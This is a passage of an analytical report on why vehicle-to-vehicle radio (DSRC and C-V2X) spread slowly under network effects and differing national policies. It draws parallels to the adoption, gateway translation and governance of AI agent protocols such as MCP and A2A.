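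C-V2X has an LTE version, which the FCC chose, and a later 5G version. LTE units can't decode the 5G signal, so a car with only the 5G radio could not warn older C-V2X cars. The plan is for the LTE radio to keep sending basic warnings while the 5G radio adds functions such as coordination between automated vehicles. In *Practical Considerations for Deployers of V2X Roadside Equipment*, a guide for road agencies, Averkamp, Leonard and colleagues (2021) compare this to AM radio, which kept working after FM arrived. They expected the 5G version to need spectrum outside the 5.9 GHz band. In 2024 the FCC refused to give carmakers another 40 megahertz, which makes that harder.

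Fitting both radios is the obvious way to bridge DSRC and C-V2X. Utah's roadside units could run both at once with no significant loss of range, but they used a 10-megahertz channel for DSRC and a 20-megahertz channel for C-V2X, which took up all 30 megahertz the FCC had left for vehicles. Averkamp and colleagues warn that the two radios can also block each other in adjacent channels as traffic grows, unless installers separate the antennas or the radios rarely transmit together. The owner therefore pays for a second radio and more careful installation. If only the roadside units have both radios, cars with different radios still can't warn each other directly.

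According to Averkamp and colleagues, agencies that switched completely from DSRC to C-V2X could keep the messages, the application logic, the link to traffic signals, the security format and the certificate system. They had to replace the radios, and programmers had to adapt software written for several DSRC channels to a single C-V2X channel and retest it. That channel might not have room for every application an agency had planned.

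*Evaluation and Synthesis of Connected Vehicle Communications Technologies*, a report from the US highway research program NCHRP, advised agencies to keep investing in things they would need with either radio, such as modern signal controllers, data collection and security. Companies that build AI agents can similarly keep permissions, records and business rules separate from the code for any one protocol.

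### Where agent protocols fit together and where they compete

Cars share a message format but not a radio, and agents have the opposite problem. MCP and A2A both send structured text over ordinary web connections, so an agent built for one can receive the other's messages, but its software may not be able to process them.

*Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. It divides the field by whether an agent is communicating with people, with programming interfaces that supply data or take actions, or with other agents. Existing phone, chat and web technology mostly handles the link to people. MCP covers the link to programming interfaces and A2A covers the link to other agents, so one system can use both without conflict, as in the route-planning example.

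MCP and A2A compete when a developer presents a whole agent as a tool. In the experiment by Predoaia and colleagues, each agent in the MCP version was behind a server with a single tool, and calling that tool started the agent. That version took 1,255 lines of code, compared with 1,898 for A2A, and each handover between agents took two steps instead of six. A company that already uses MCP for its tools might see little reason to add a second protocol.

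The researchers also checked both protocols against seven requirements. The only one that A2A met and MCP failed was support for multi-turn conversations, in which an agent can ask for clarification before continuing. MCP has been moving into this area, and its November 2025 version added an experimental way to track long tasks.

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol competed directly with A2A until it merged into A2A. DSRC and C-V2X could not have merged this way, because no agreement between their backers would have changed the radios already in cars.

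Protocols for purchases are less settled. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent place an order and pass payment details to a shop. It is also abbreviated ACP but is unrelated to IBM's protocol. The same month, Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol for showing a shop or bank that a customer authorized a payment. In January 2026, Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, which competes more directly with the OpenAI and Stripe protocol because it covers shopping from product search to checkout.

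The card companies have their own systems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots, and Mastercard's Agent Pay handles card payments by agents. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to cover events up to August 2026, still lists the Visa, Mastercard and Stripe protocols separately. A shop can support several of them, much as it accepts several kinds of card, but it has to build and maintain each connection.

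### What a gateway can lose

A gateway is a program that accepts requests in one protocol and passes them on in another. One gateway on a server can connect thousands of agents, and its owner can update it at any time. This is the main reason to expect a split between agent protocols to do less damage than the split between radios.

A roadside unit with both radios could receive a signed Basic Safety Message over DSRC and send the same data over C-V2X. This would add some delay and work only near such a unit, but the receiving car could still check the original signature. A gateway between agent protocols lacks this advantage because it has to rewrite the message. If it translates a vendor's signed Agent Card, for example, the vendor's signature no longer matches, and the client has to trust the gateway instead.

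Suppose the planning agent supports only basic MCP tool calls and the vendor's route agent supports only A2A. The gateway presents the vendor's agent as a tool named "plan route". The planning agent calls it with a start, a destination and a request to avoid tolls, and the gateway opens an A2A task. The vendor's agent needs a departure time, so it sets the task to *input required* and asks for one. A basic tool call has no such state and returns either a result or an error.

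The gateway could return the question as if it were the result. A language model would probably recognize it as a question and call the tool again with a time, but this would open a new task unless the gateway had kept track of the old one. The gateway could report an error, and the planning agent might then give up on a vendor that was ready to help. Or the gateway could fill in the current time, and the planning agent would get a route that looks complete but might be wrong for a customer leaving in tomorrow's rush hour.

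A developer can solve this by adding the A2A task ID to the tool's inputs and outputs, so that the planning agent can answer the question within the same task. Newer MCP features for requesting missing information can also help, if both sides support them. But each gateway may handle the problem differently, and then agents need special instructions for each one.

Predoaia and colleagues' experiment can't show how often this would cause trouble, because their agents never asked for clarification. The researchers assessed that requirement by reading the specifications. Petrova and colleagues argue that language models now do much of the interpretation that older agent systems left to fixed platforms and data formats. A model could therefore make up for many imperfect translations, though it might not interpret the same message the same way every time.

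Permissions are harder to carry across. Rosenberg and Jennings distinguish between an agent that uses its company's account with another service and one that uses access granted by a particular customer. If the gateway logs in to the vendor with its own account, the vendor can't tell which customer a request is for. It might refuse to use a customer's saved addresses, or give the gateway access to every customer's. To avoid this, the gateway has to pass on each customer's permission, including its limits.

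If the route turns out wrong, the vendor's records may show only that the gateway supplied the departure time. The planning agent's records show a request without a time and a successful result, so neither company can see the mistake from its own records. Predoaia and colleagues found that neither protocol has a built-in identifier that links all the parts of a job across several agents, so the companies would need to add one and make sure the gateway preserved it.

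A gateway could offer only the functions it can translate in full and return a clear error for everything else. That would prevent the invented departure time, but the planning agent could then use the vendor only for requests that need no follow-up questions.

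## Why carmakers had little to gain from going first

Agreeing on a single radio would not have made V2V worth buying. The first car with V2V gives its owner no warnings, because no other car is sending messages, and each later buyer's benefit depends on how many people already have it. In the mid-1980s the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analyzed markets in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied how an industry in such a market can get stuck. Their ideas help explain why carmakers that publicly supported V2V mostly did not install it.

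### From equipped cars to covered encounters

V2V can help prevent a collision only if both cars have it. Let *p* be the penetration rate, the share of vehicles on the road with working V2V equipment. If cars meet at random, the chance that both have it is *p*². At a penetration rate of 10%, V2V covers 1% of encounters. To cover half of them, the rate has to reach about 71%.

The penetration rate rises only as fast as owners replace their cars. According to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), Americans registered just over 16 million new light vehicles in 2024, when 289 million were in use. New vehicles therefore made up about 5.5% of the fleet. If every new car had V2V from now on, the rate would be a little over 27% after five years, and V2V would cover about 7.5% of encounters.

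NHTSA made a similar projection for its 2017 proposal, which it later withdrew. Half of new cars would have carried a radio in the first year, three-quarters in the second and all from the third. The agency expected 27.4% of the fleet to have radios in the fifth year, and its figures imply that new cars would make up about 6.5% of the fleet each year. At the lower 2024 turnover, the same schedule would give about 23%.

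A radio can't warn drivers without additional software, which NHTSA expected carmakers to introduce later than the radios. The table shows NHTSA's projections for a warning about cars approaching from the side at an intersection.

| Year of the rule | Vehicles with a radio | Vehicles with warning software | Crossing encounters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.4% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 55.8% | 33.7% | 26.2% |
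| 15 | 77.6% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 20 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| 30 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

The last column matches the rule that V2V covers an encounter when both cars have a radio and at least one has the software. Even under a government mandate, buyers would have been paying for the equipment for a decade before it covered much more than a quarter of these encounters.

### The point at which buying pays

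A buyer's decision depends on three amounts. The stand-alone value, *a*, is what the equipment is worth to its owner when nobody else has it. The network value, *b*, is the additional benefit when everyone has it, and *c* is the cost. An owner who already has V2V needs only the other car to have it too, and the chance of that is *p*. Buying therefore pays when

*a* + *b*·*p* ≥ *c*

In an invented example, the equipment costs $200, has no stand-alone value and would be worth $500 if every car had it. If 10% of cars have it, it is worth $50, so a sensible buyer declines. At 40%, it is worth $200 and the buyer breaks even. In general, this tipping point is (*c* − *a*)/*b*, where *c* is the cost, *a* the stand-alone value and *b* the value added when every car has the equipment.

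When *a* is less than *c* but *a* + *b* is greater than *c*, there are two stable outcomes: no car has V2V and nobody gains by buying it, or every car has it and every owner gains by keeping it. Between them is an unstable tipping point. Just below it, new buyers decline V2V, and the adoption rate falls to zero as equipped cars are scrapped. Just above it, every new buyer wants V2V and the rate climbs to 100%. All owners would be better off at 100%, but no single owner can bring that about.

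The problem disappears when *a* is at least *c*, because the first buyer gains at once and each purchase makes the next one more attractive. Suppose the $200 unit also received traffic-light timings from roadside equipment. If drivers valued that at $100, the tipping point would fall from 40% to 20%, and at $200 it would disappear.

Farrell and Saloner used the term "excess inertia" for when an industry stays with an old technology even though its members would prefer to move together to a new one. In their 1985 model, identical firms that know one another's preferences do switch. Firms that are unsure of one another's preferences may not, because each may be willing to follow but unwilling to lead. American carmakers faced similar uncertainty, since they did not know which radio their competitors would choose or whether the government would require one.

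### The trial in Ann Arbor

People who live and work in the same town often meet one another's cars, so V2V can be useful in a town where many cars have it, even if almost no cars nationally do. The Department of Transportation relied on this for its Safety Pilot Model Deployment, which began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in August 2012. The pilot covered about 73 lane-miles of road, according to the Federal Highway Administration's page *Safety Pilot (2010 – 2014)*.

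*Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Nodine, Stevens and colleagues, 2015) describes how much effort it took to make equipped cars meet. Of about 2,800 vehicles, most carried simple devices that broadcast messages but gave their drivers no warnings. Another 293 drivers had add-on units that could warn them, and 127 took turns driving cars with built-in V2V for about six months each. The planners had calculated that a little over 100 test drivers would need 2,500 to 3,000 other equipped vehicles around them to produce enough alerts to study.

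The organizers recruited drivers mainly through the local public schools and the university hospital, and paid them $200 each. They asked applicants which roads they used most. For the second half of the trial, they gave the cars with built-in V2V to participants whose recorded trips made encounters most likely.

The built-in systems issued 2,454 alerts of an imminent crash, an average of about four per 1,000 miles in the first half and three in the second. Only about a third of the forward-collision alerts were for a vehicle in the driver's path. These alerts were least accurate for stopped vehicles, probably because the system gave them from farther away, where it was harder to tell which lane a vehicle was in. In the first half, 61% of intersection alerts were false, mostly because of vehicles on highway ramps and overpasses, but a software update cut this to 6%.

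Nodine and colleagues saw no case in which an alert made driving less safe. After the update, more than half of the drivers rated each type of warning desirable, though they were more neutral about the system as a whole. More than half said they would not use V2V if it meant sharing their location and travel patterns with businesses, the government and other organizations.

The trial showed that equipment from eight carmakers or groups could exchange messages on public roads and that the warnings could work. It did not measure how many crashes the warnings prevented, which researchers estimated separately with simulations. Because the organizers supplied the equipment and made sure the town had many other users, the trial could not test whether a buyer would pay for V2V in a place where almost nobody else had it.

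### What NHTSA expected V2V to cost and save

NHTSA put the cost at $135 to $301 per new vehicle. The low figure is an average for the first year, when half of new vehicles would have had no radio, and the high one is for two radios per car. Both include installation, the security system and the fuel needed to carry about three extra pounds. Guillaume Devauchelle of the parts maker Valeo gave a far lower estimate of $15 to $20 to add V2X to a car, in Mobility Engineering Tech's *FCC Actions, Incompatible Options Muddy V2X Outlook* (about 2020). A lower price brings the tipping point closer, but a buyer who gets nothing from the equipment at first still has no reason to spend $20 on it.

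To estimate the benefits, NHTSA multiplied the number of relevant crashes by the share that warnings would prevent and by the share of encounters covered. It counted only two warnings, one for cars approaching from the side and one for left turns across oncoming traffic. Together they applied to about 1.06 million crashes a year. In simulations, the side-approach warning prevented 43% to 56% of the crashes it was meant for, and the left-turn warning prevented 37% to 63%.

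The agency estimated that after 30 years, with V2V in nearly every car, there would be 424,901 to 594,569 fewer crashes and 955 to 1,321 fewer deaths a year. It valued the savings at $53 billion to $71 billion a year, against annual costs of $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion. But the costs would come first, so if the rule had taken effect in 2021, total benefits would not have overtaken total costs until sometime between 2029 and 2032.

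NHTSA argued that the market would not achieve this by itself. Each person who buys V2V also makes other equipped drivers safer, but has no financial reason to consider their safety. In the model, the combined benefit for *N* vehicles is *N*·*b*·*p*², so one more equipped car adds 2·*b*·*p*. Half of that goes to its owner and half to the other owners it meets, so buyers consider only half the network benefit they create. The agency also expected carmakers to hesitate, because they would have to keep installing V2V for years without knowing whether demand would follow.

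The agency considered a milder rule that would have set standards only for cars whose makers chose to install V2V, but rejected it because it thought too few cars would have the equipment. A mandate doesn't depend on voluntary adoption reaching a tipping point, because buyers no longer choose whether to get the equipment.

The agency's figures can also be used to make a rough estimate of the penetration rate at which V2V would start to pay for itself. The projected savings in the 30th year come to about $2,700 to $3,700 for each of the roughly 19.4 million new vehicles expected that year. The cost per vehicle by then would be about $200 to $250. If V2V had no stand-alone value, it would start to pay for itself at a penetration rate of 5% to 9%.

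That is optimistic, because it assumes a buyer cares about every dollar of harm avoided, including costs that fall on insurers, and doesn't mind waiting years for the benefit. A buyer who counted only a fifth of the savings would wait until 27% to 46% of vehicles had V2V. Even 5% of today's fleet is more than 14 million vehicles, or most of a year's sales by all carmakers, so no single company could reach that share quickly.

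### The carmakers that moved early

General Motors was the only carmaker that had sold V2V in the United States, according to *Automakers to Blame for Potential Loss of V2X Spectrum*, an opinion piece in Mobility Engineering Tech from about 2019. GM installed it in the Cadillac CTS from 2017 to 2019 and sold fewer than 50,000 of these cars, less than 0.02% of the present American fleet. If cars met at random, a driver of one would meet another in fewer than one in 5,000 encounters.

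Toyota launched DSRC on some models in Japan in 2015 and planned to bring it to the United States, but dropped the plan. Volkswagen went further in Europe, where it made V2V standard on the new Golf even though a proposed European rule had just failed. Making V2V standard on a popular model avoids having to convince individual buyers. But Volkswagen still has to recover the cost, and part of the benefit goes to competitors. If another carmaker installs a compatible radio later, its customers can receive warnings from the new Golfs already on the road.

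The opinion piece blamed the industry for the loss of its radio spectrum. It argued that millions of cars might already have been exchanging messages if the companies that praised V2V had installed it. It described their conduct fairly, and more radios might have helped their case with the FCC, but their customers would have noticed little difference. The carmakers later offered the FCC to deploy five million radios. Even if all of them had gone into cars, both cars would have had one in only about 0.03% of encounters nationwide.

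### How cameras and radar took the easier crashes

A buyer who wanted a safer car could choose one with radar, which worked from the first day because it can detect a slowing car ahead whether or not that car has any special equipment. Only the car behind needs radar to detect a potential rear-end crash, so coverage rises with *p* instead of *p*². When 27% of cars have radar, it covers about 27% of potential rear-end crashes, compared with about 7.5% for V2V.

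Sensor systems spread without a government mandate. NHTSA reported that forward-collision warning was standard or optional on 57% of new cars in 2015, up from 11% in 2011. It was standard on fewer than 6%, so many buyers could still decline it. In 2016 carmakers voluntarily agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on future models.

This reduced *b*, because V2V adds no benefit when radar already prevents the crash. NHTSA counted 3.4 million crashes a year involving two or more vehicles, all of them light. About 58% were rear-end or lane-change crashes, which sensors can address. Another 31% happened when cars crossed paths at an intersection or turned left across traffic. The agency based its benefit estimate on this second group alone because it thought only V2V could provide effective warnings for those crashes. A smaller *b* raises the tipping point. If sensors removed half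 of the network value in the $200 example, the tipping point would rise from 40% penetration to 80%.

Supporters of V2V replied, correctly, that a camera or radar can't see around a corner. In the United States, the crossing and left-turn crashes also caused nearly five times as many deaths per crash as the rear-end and lane-change group. At an industry meeting covered by Mobility Engineering Tech, Bettina Erdem of Continental said that onboard systems could not prevent 60% of serious and fatal intersection accidents. Continental sells car electronics, so it may have had a commercial interest in that claim.

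The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told NHTSA that sensors might improve so much while V2V spread through the fleet that the extra benefit of V2V would be hard to measure. The agency answered that the two technologies complement each other, since V2V can confirm what a sensor detects and cover what it misses. This is a good argument for having both in a car, but it does not show how many additional crashes V2V would prevent 20 years later, when nearly every car might brake by itself.

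Developers of driverless vehicles also had to plan for roads on which most cars had no V2V. TuSimple, a driverless-truck developer, decided to rely entirely on its own sensors. Its product chief, Chuck Price, told Mobility Engineering Tech that the trucks had to interpret their surroundings without V2X. He added that V2V could still be useful if TuSimple's vehicles communicated only with one another. A fleet owner can equip a group of its own vehicles, which an ordinary car buyer can't do.

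### What an AI agent's owner gains from going first

MCP has a high stand-alone value. A company can put an MCP server in front of its own customer database and connect its agent to it, even if no other company uses the protocol. If this saves more programming work than it takes, *a* is already greater than *c*. MCP also has a network benefit, because any agent with an MCP client can potentially use a new server, but the first adopter doesn't have to wait for that benefit.

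A2A can also be useful within one company, for instance to connect agents that different departments built. Between companies, though, both sides need compatible software. The planning agent from the earlier example gains nothing from A2A if none of the vendors with good maps support it.

Commitments to strangers are the closest match to V2V. When the vendor promises a route within one minute and backs the promise with a deposit, both companies need a common way to write the promise, someone to hold the deposit and a rule for deciding whether the route was late. A vendor that builds all this before any client recognizes it gets little in return for the work.

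The share *p* also has to mean something different for AI agents. An equipped car broadcasts its position automatically, so the number of radios is a reasonable guide to how useful V2V will be. But an agent's owner can install software for making promises and then break them. The next adopter therefore cares about the share of potential partners that keep their promises, and a few prominent breaches could lower that share even as more companies installed the software.

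Agents have an easier route past the tipping point. A driver can't choose which cars to meet, but two companies that do business every day can agree to adopt a protocol together. Between them, *p* is then 100%, whatever the rest of the market does. Commitments may therefore spread first among regular partners, who already have contracts and reputations to rely on, and only later among strangers, who would benefit most from them.

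The adoption evidence from 2026 is thin. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, credit MCP with over 1,000 community integrations and built-in support in AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. An integration is a published connector, and the count doesn't show how many companies use each one. Kang and Diponegoro also cite Amazon's report that AgentCore customers had grown to 17 working agents within a year, but that figure describes the size of companies' own fleets and doesn't show that those agents deal with anyone outside.

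Kang and Diponegoro describe A2A as a specification that developers can extend. It has four official example extensions, including one for timestamps and one for tracing messages. They found no extension for group decisions, such as rules for admitting members or voting, although A2A had been public for more than six months. This absence fits the model, since voting rules are worthless to a company that adopts them alone. It might also mean that few companies want their agents to vote.

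None of these numbers measures how many tasks one company's agent completes for another company's agent. That count would be the nearest equivalent to covered encounters between cars, and it could stay close to zero even if a protocol had thousands of published integrations.

Designers can make commitments easier to adopt by ensuring they are useful on their own. For example, a signed record of what an agent promised and delivered could help its owner find mistakes and settle complaints even if no other company's software could read it. The first adopter would have a reason to keep these records, and later partners could build on them.

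## What other governments required, and who sets the rules for agent protocols

The American effort lacked both a lasting choice of radio and a requirement to install one, so it is hard to tell which gap did more harm. Other governments chose differently, but their results allow only a rough comparison because the countries also differ in their car industries, their spending on roadside equipment and the pressure their governments can put on manufacturers. The table separates what was in force in late 2026 from drafts and press reports.

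| Place | Radio | In force | Draft, planned or reported | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | None named; ITS-G5 proposed in 2019 | A band for safety messages | None found here | Carmakers choose for themselves |
| China | C-V2X (LTE) | Voluntary standards | Draft duty for new commercial vehicles; wider duty reported by one unnamed source | 4.03% of new passenger cars |
| India | C-V2X (LTE) | A license-free band | Draft duty for all new vehicles from October 2028 | Technical standard unfinished in August 2026 |
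| Japan | Its own system at 760 MHz | A separate band | None found here | V2V on some Toyota models |
| South Korea | C-V2X (LTE), chosen in 2023 | A band for transport messages | Move to 5G from 2027 | Pilot projects |

### Europe's vote against a named radio

On March 13, 2019, the European Commission, the EU's executive, submitted a regulation on "cooperative intelligent transport systems", the EU's term for V2V and related roadside messages. The regulation set specifications for equipment that companies chose to sell but did not require carmakers to install any. It relied on ITS-G5 for direct messages between cars. A review clause would have let the Commission add cellular radios later, but by then ITS-G5 would have had a head start.

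Volkswagen, Toyota and Renault had backed the Wi-Fi-based radio, according to Mondaq's *EU Council Rejects European Commission's WiFi Plans For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles*. Its main advantage was that carmakers and suppliers had already developed it. Telecommunications companies wanted the regulation stopped. Three industry groups with an interest in C-V2X (ETNO, 5GAA and GSMA) argued in an open letter, *Europe should avoid a false start on C-ITS* (2019), that the regulation ignored newer technology and violated technology neutrality, the principle that a law should set the goal and let companies choose the means. GSMA, which represents mobile operators, also told the European Parliament that only one carmaker in Europe planned to put the Wi-Fi technology in a model by 2020.

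The regulation would take effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objected in time. ITPro's *EU Commission's connected car plans rejected by member states* reports that the Parliament's transport committee recommended rejection, but the full Parliament voted against it. The Council of the European Union's note for ministers, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.3.2019 supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2019), records that on June 26 seven governments intended to object, four supported the regulation and many were undecided. Eight days later there were enough votes to block it. Agence Europe's *EU Council confirms objection to delegated act* (2019) counts 21 governments against, and the Council formally objected on July 8.

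ETSC's *Setback for quick adoption of EU connected vehicle and infrastructure standard* (2019) attributed the regulation's defeat to the dispute over neutrality. But the undecided governments had also been studying an opinion from the Council's lawyers, who doubted that parts of the regulation were lawful. According to GSMA's director, one doubt was whether the Commission was giving itself powers it did not have. The vote is therefore weak evidence about which radio the governments preferred.

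In October 2020 the European Commission set aside 5.875 to 5.935 GHz for safety-related transport messages without specifying a radio technology. Volkswagen had already put ITS-G5 in the new Golf. Yet *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that covers Europe only briefly, lists Volkswagen, Audi, Mercedes-Benz and BMW as having chosen C-V2X for the future. If that is right, new Volkswagens will need both C-V2X and ITS-G5 to warn the Golfs already on the road.

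### China's voluntary standards

China chose C-V2X early and reserved spectrum for its LTE version in 2018. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements and test methods of vehicular information interactive systems* (2025) gives carmakers a common specification for the equipment. The standard is voluntary, so carmakers can sell cars without V2V.

Most new passenger cars lack C-V2X. 范 cites industry data showing that manufacturers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-installed C-V2X in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of new ones. Those deliveries were up 13.63% from a year earlier. If they kept growing at that rate and the market stayed the same size, half of new cars would have C-V2X after about 20 years. Even if 4.03% of all cars on the road had it, both cars would be equipped in only about one of every 600 random encounters.

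The reason was partly commercial. Fan Ju, a manager at a company that sells C-V2X equipment, told the newspaper that some carmakers expect a large screen to attract more buyers. Public spending had not overcome this reluctance. By early 2026 China had more than 11,000 intelligent roadside units, and in 2024 the government had chosen 20 cities for trials that connect cars, roads and cloud computers. Drivers in those places could benefit from V2V before many other cars had it.

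In July 2026 the transport ministry published a draft standard for commercial vehicles, this time a compulsory one. All new commercial buses, trucks and tractor units would need a factory-installed LTE C-V2X radio, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. If it took effect on January 1, 2027, the requirement would begin in February 2029. A compulsory standard for vehicles more generally is much less certain. One unnamed person in the C-V2X industry told the newspaper that a working group of several dozen organizations had started on it.

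China also encourages C-V2X through its safety ratings for new cars. The 2027 edition tightens three existing C-V2X tests and adds three more. The tests cover situations such as a vehicle crossing from behind an obstruction. Carmakers can ignore them, but they lose rating points, which buyers may notice. Europe's ratings also take V2X into account.

### India's deadline and unfinished standard

In January 2026 India's road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said the government planned to require V2V by the end of the year (Dhaka, 2026, *Gadkari proposes mandatory V2V communication by end of 2026*). By summer the date had slipped by almost two years. Under the ministry's draft rule, described in NDTV's *How New Vehicles Will Get Crash Warnings With V2V Technology From 2028*, any V2V system installed from October 1, 2027 would have to comply with a new Indian standard, AIS-230, but manufacturers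 could still leave V2V out. From October 1, 2028, every new car, bus, truck, two-wheeler and three-wheeler would need a V2V system. The standard specifies C-V2X in the 5.875 to 5.925 GHz band.

The rule was still a draft in late October 2026, when 范 wrote that India would be the first country to require V2V on a large scale if the plan went through. No final version had been reported by early December.

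India has so far avoided the American conflict between road and radio regulators. The road ministry formed a joint task force with the telecommunications department, and the department exempted the band from licensing in June 2026, before the ministry published its draft. India's telecommunications regulator had opened a consultation on V2X rules in April, which the carmakers' association, SIAM (2026), welcomed.

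The technical work is further behind. In late August, 5GAA (2026) said that AIS-230 was "not yet finalised", which left carmakers at most 25 months to turn a finished standard into tested products. Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* notes that carmakers must also make sure their equipment works with other manufacturers' equipment. 5GAA supports the requirement and promotes C-V2X, so its request for more time is fairly credible. It suggested separate dates for different vehicle types and for newly approved models. It also asked the ministry to clarify the rules for add-on units, which could equip vehicles already on the road.

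Two-wheelers are the hardest case. They make up most new vehicle sales in India, and without them the system would miss much of the country's traffic. But many are cheap, and earlier estimates cited by Autocar India put the equipment at 5,000 to 7,000 rupees per vehicle, very roughly $50 to $80. A motorcycle also has less room than a car for a screen and an antenna.

The Policy Circle opinion piece *Vehicle-to-vehicle communication faces an India road test* objected that the ministry had published no evidence from Indian roads on how accurate the warnings are or how drivers respond to them. The United States had such evidence from Ann Arbor but never issued its rule, while India may issue a rule first and collect the evidence during the voluntary year.

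### Japan's own band and South Korea's second change of radio

Japan put its system at 760 MHz, far below the 5.9 GHz range used elsewhere. Lower frequencies bend around obstacles more easily, but carmakers need different hardware for Japan. Qualcomm plans to support both frequencies in its C-V2X chips, which would reduce that cost, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips*. South Korea began trials in 2014, but its science ministry wanted LTE and its transport ministry wanted DSRC. *지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야* (정, 2026) describes a deadlock of about two years in which the trials shrank. The government chose LTE in 2023, but the planned nationwide project never followed. *자율주행용 5G 주파수 찾는다…"통신 고도화* (정, 2026) reports that the science ministry now intends to finish a 5G spectrum plan by the end of 2026 and begin converting in 2027. The 5G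 radios would probably get 40 megahertz, twice what LTE uses now. Because LTE units cannot decode the 5G signal, South Korea would have to keep both running or replace the equipment from its trials. The change would cost less because so few cars have LTE units, but that also means 12 years of work have led to little deployment.

### The case for one radio and the case for neutrality

The best argument for a regulator to name one type of radio is that two cars need compatible radios to warn each other. If a share *s* of equipped cars has one type and the rest have the other, the chance that two equipped cars can communicate is *s*² + (1 − *s*)². An even split gives 50%, and a split of 80 to 20 gives 68%. Carmakers might eventually settle on one type without help, but the cars they sell in the meantime will stay on the road for years. A regulator can prevent this loss by picking a radio that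 is good enough, even if it isn't the best, and keeping to it.

Governments have struggled to keep to a choice. The FCC tied its band to DSRC in 1999 and reversed itself 21 years later. South Korea plans to start replacing LTE four years after choosing it. If the European regulation had survived, it would have favored ITS-G5 shortly before several large carmakers reportedly turned to C-V2X. Supporters of neutrality can reasonably argue that regulators know less than manufacturers about which technology will last, and that a legal preference protects the older one from competition.

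Companies also invoke neutrality when it suits them. 5GAA (2019) welcomed the European vote and promised to work for rules "inclusive of all available technical solutions". Seven years later it applauded an Indian plan that specifies only C-V2X. The argument for neutrality may still be right, but a regulator should not treat it as disinterested advice.

The results don't clearly favor either policy. China named one radio, and about one new car in 25 came with it. South Korea also named one but got only pilot projects, while adoption in Europe, which stayed neutral, was scattered. In all three, carmakers were free to leave V2V out of passenger cars, and most did. The lack of a reason to install any radio therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice between radios. No country has yet required ordinary cars to have one named radio, so India would be the first test of that policy.

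A government that requires cars to have radios should name one type, or at least require all types to communicate with one another. Otherwise it would force buyers to pay for equipment that cannot warn many of the cars around them. Leaving the choice of protocol open is less of a problem for agents, since a server can support two protocols at once and its owner can drop one later.

### Who writes the rules for agents

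No regulator decides which protocol agents may use, and the companies that build agents write most of the rules. According to Rosenberg and Jennings, one company was still driving each of three main efforts in May 2025: Anthropic for MCP, Google for A2A, and Cisco for Agntcy, a framework for connecting agents from different developers.

All three companies have since moved their projects to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software. Google transferred A2A in June 2025, and Cisco transferred Agntcy the next month. In December 2025 the foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP as one of its first projects, and A2A joined it in August 2026. The new foundation collects membership fees and pays for shared work, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. Many of these maintainers work for companies that sell products based on the protocols. The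 transfers make it harder for one company to close a protocol to its competitors, but they do not give users or governments a vote.

MCP's maintainers handle major changes through Specification Enhancement Proposals, a process modeled on the one for the programming language Python. Suppose a developer wants MCP servers to state how long a tool call will probably take. Under the procedure that the maintainers published in 2025, the idea would pass through these steps:

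1. The developer discusses the idea with other contributors and writes a proposal. It explains the problem, the exact change, the effect on existing software and any security risks.
2. A maintainer agrees to sponsor the proposal. If nobody does so within six months, it becomes dormant.
3. The sponsor asks for improvements and submits the proposal for formal review.
4. The core maintainers, a small group responsible for the whole specification, accept it, reject it or return it for revision.
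5. Contributors complete a working version in code. The proposal then becomes final and can enter a later release.

MCP's lead maintainers, originally its two creators at Anthropic, can veto a decision. The process for changing MCP can finish in months, whereas NHTSA never finished its V2V rule. But NHTSA had to consider public comments, and a court could have reviewed its reasons for a final rule. A company that loses an argument over MCP can only try to persuade the maintainers, leave the change out of its own products or develop a separate version.

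Official standards bodies have a smaller role. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), anyone can submit a draft, but it becomes a standard only after a working group adopts it, reaches rough consensus and passes wider review. Rosenberg and Jennings wrote their draft to prepare for possible standards work on agent protocols. They thought these protocols might become a new layer of the internet, above those that carry web pages and calls, and therefore needed careful attention to security and privacy. Their draft had no official standing and expired in November 2025.

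The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a community group on agent protocols. Such groups can publish specifications, but these are not W3C standards. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers interoperability, security and identity. NIST can bring companies together and publish guidance, but it cannot force private companies to follow that guidance.

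Existing legal duties mostly depend on what an AI system does, whichever protocol it uses. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It also has rules requiring automatic logs and reports of serious incidents for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, although the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules. An agent that plans driving routes would usually not be high-risk. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but a vendor's broken promise about a route would not count as one. Neither law requires companies to use MCP or A2A.

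### What a government could require of agents

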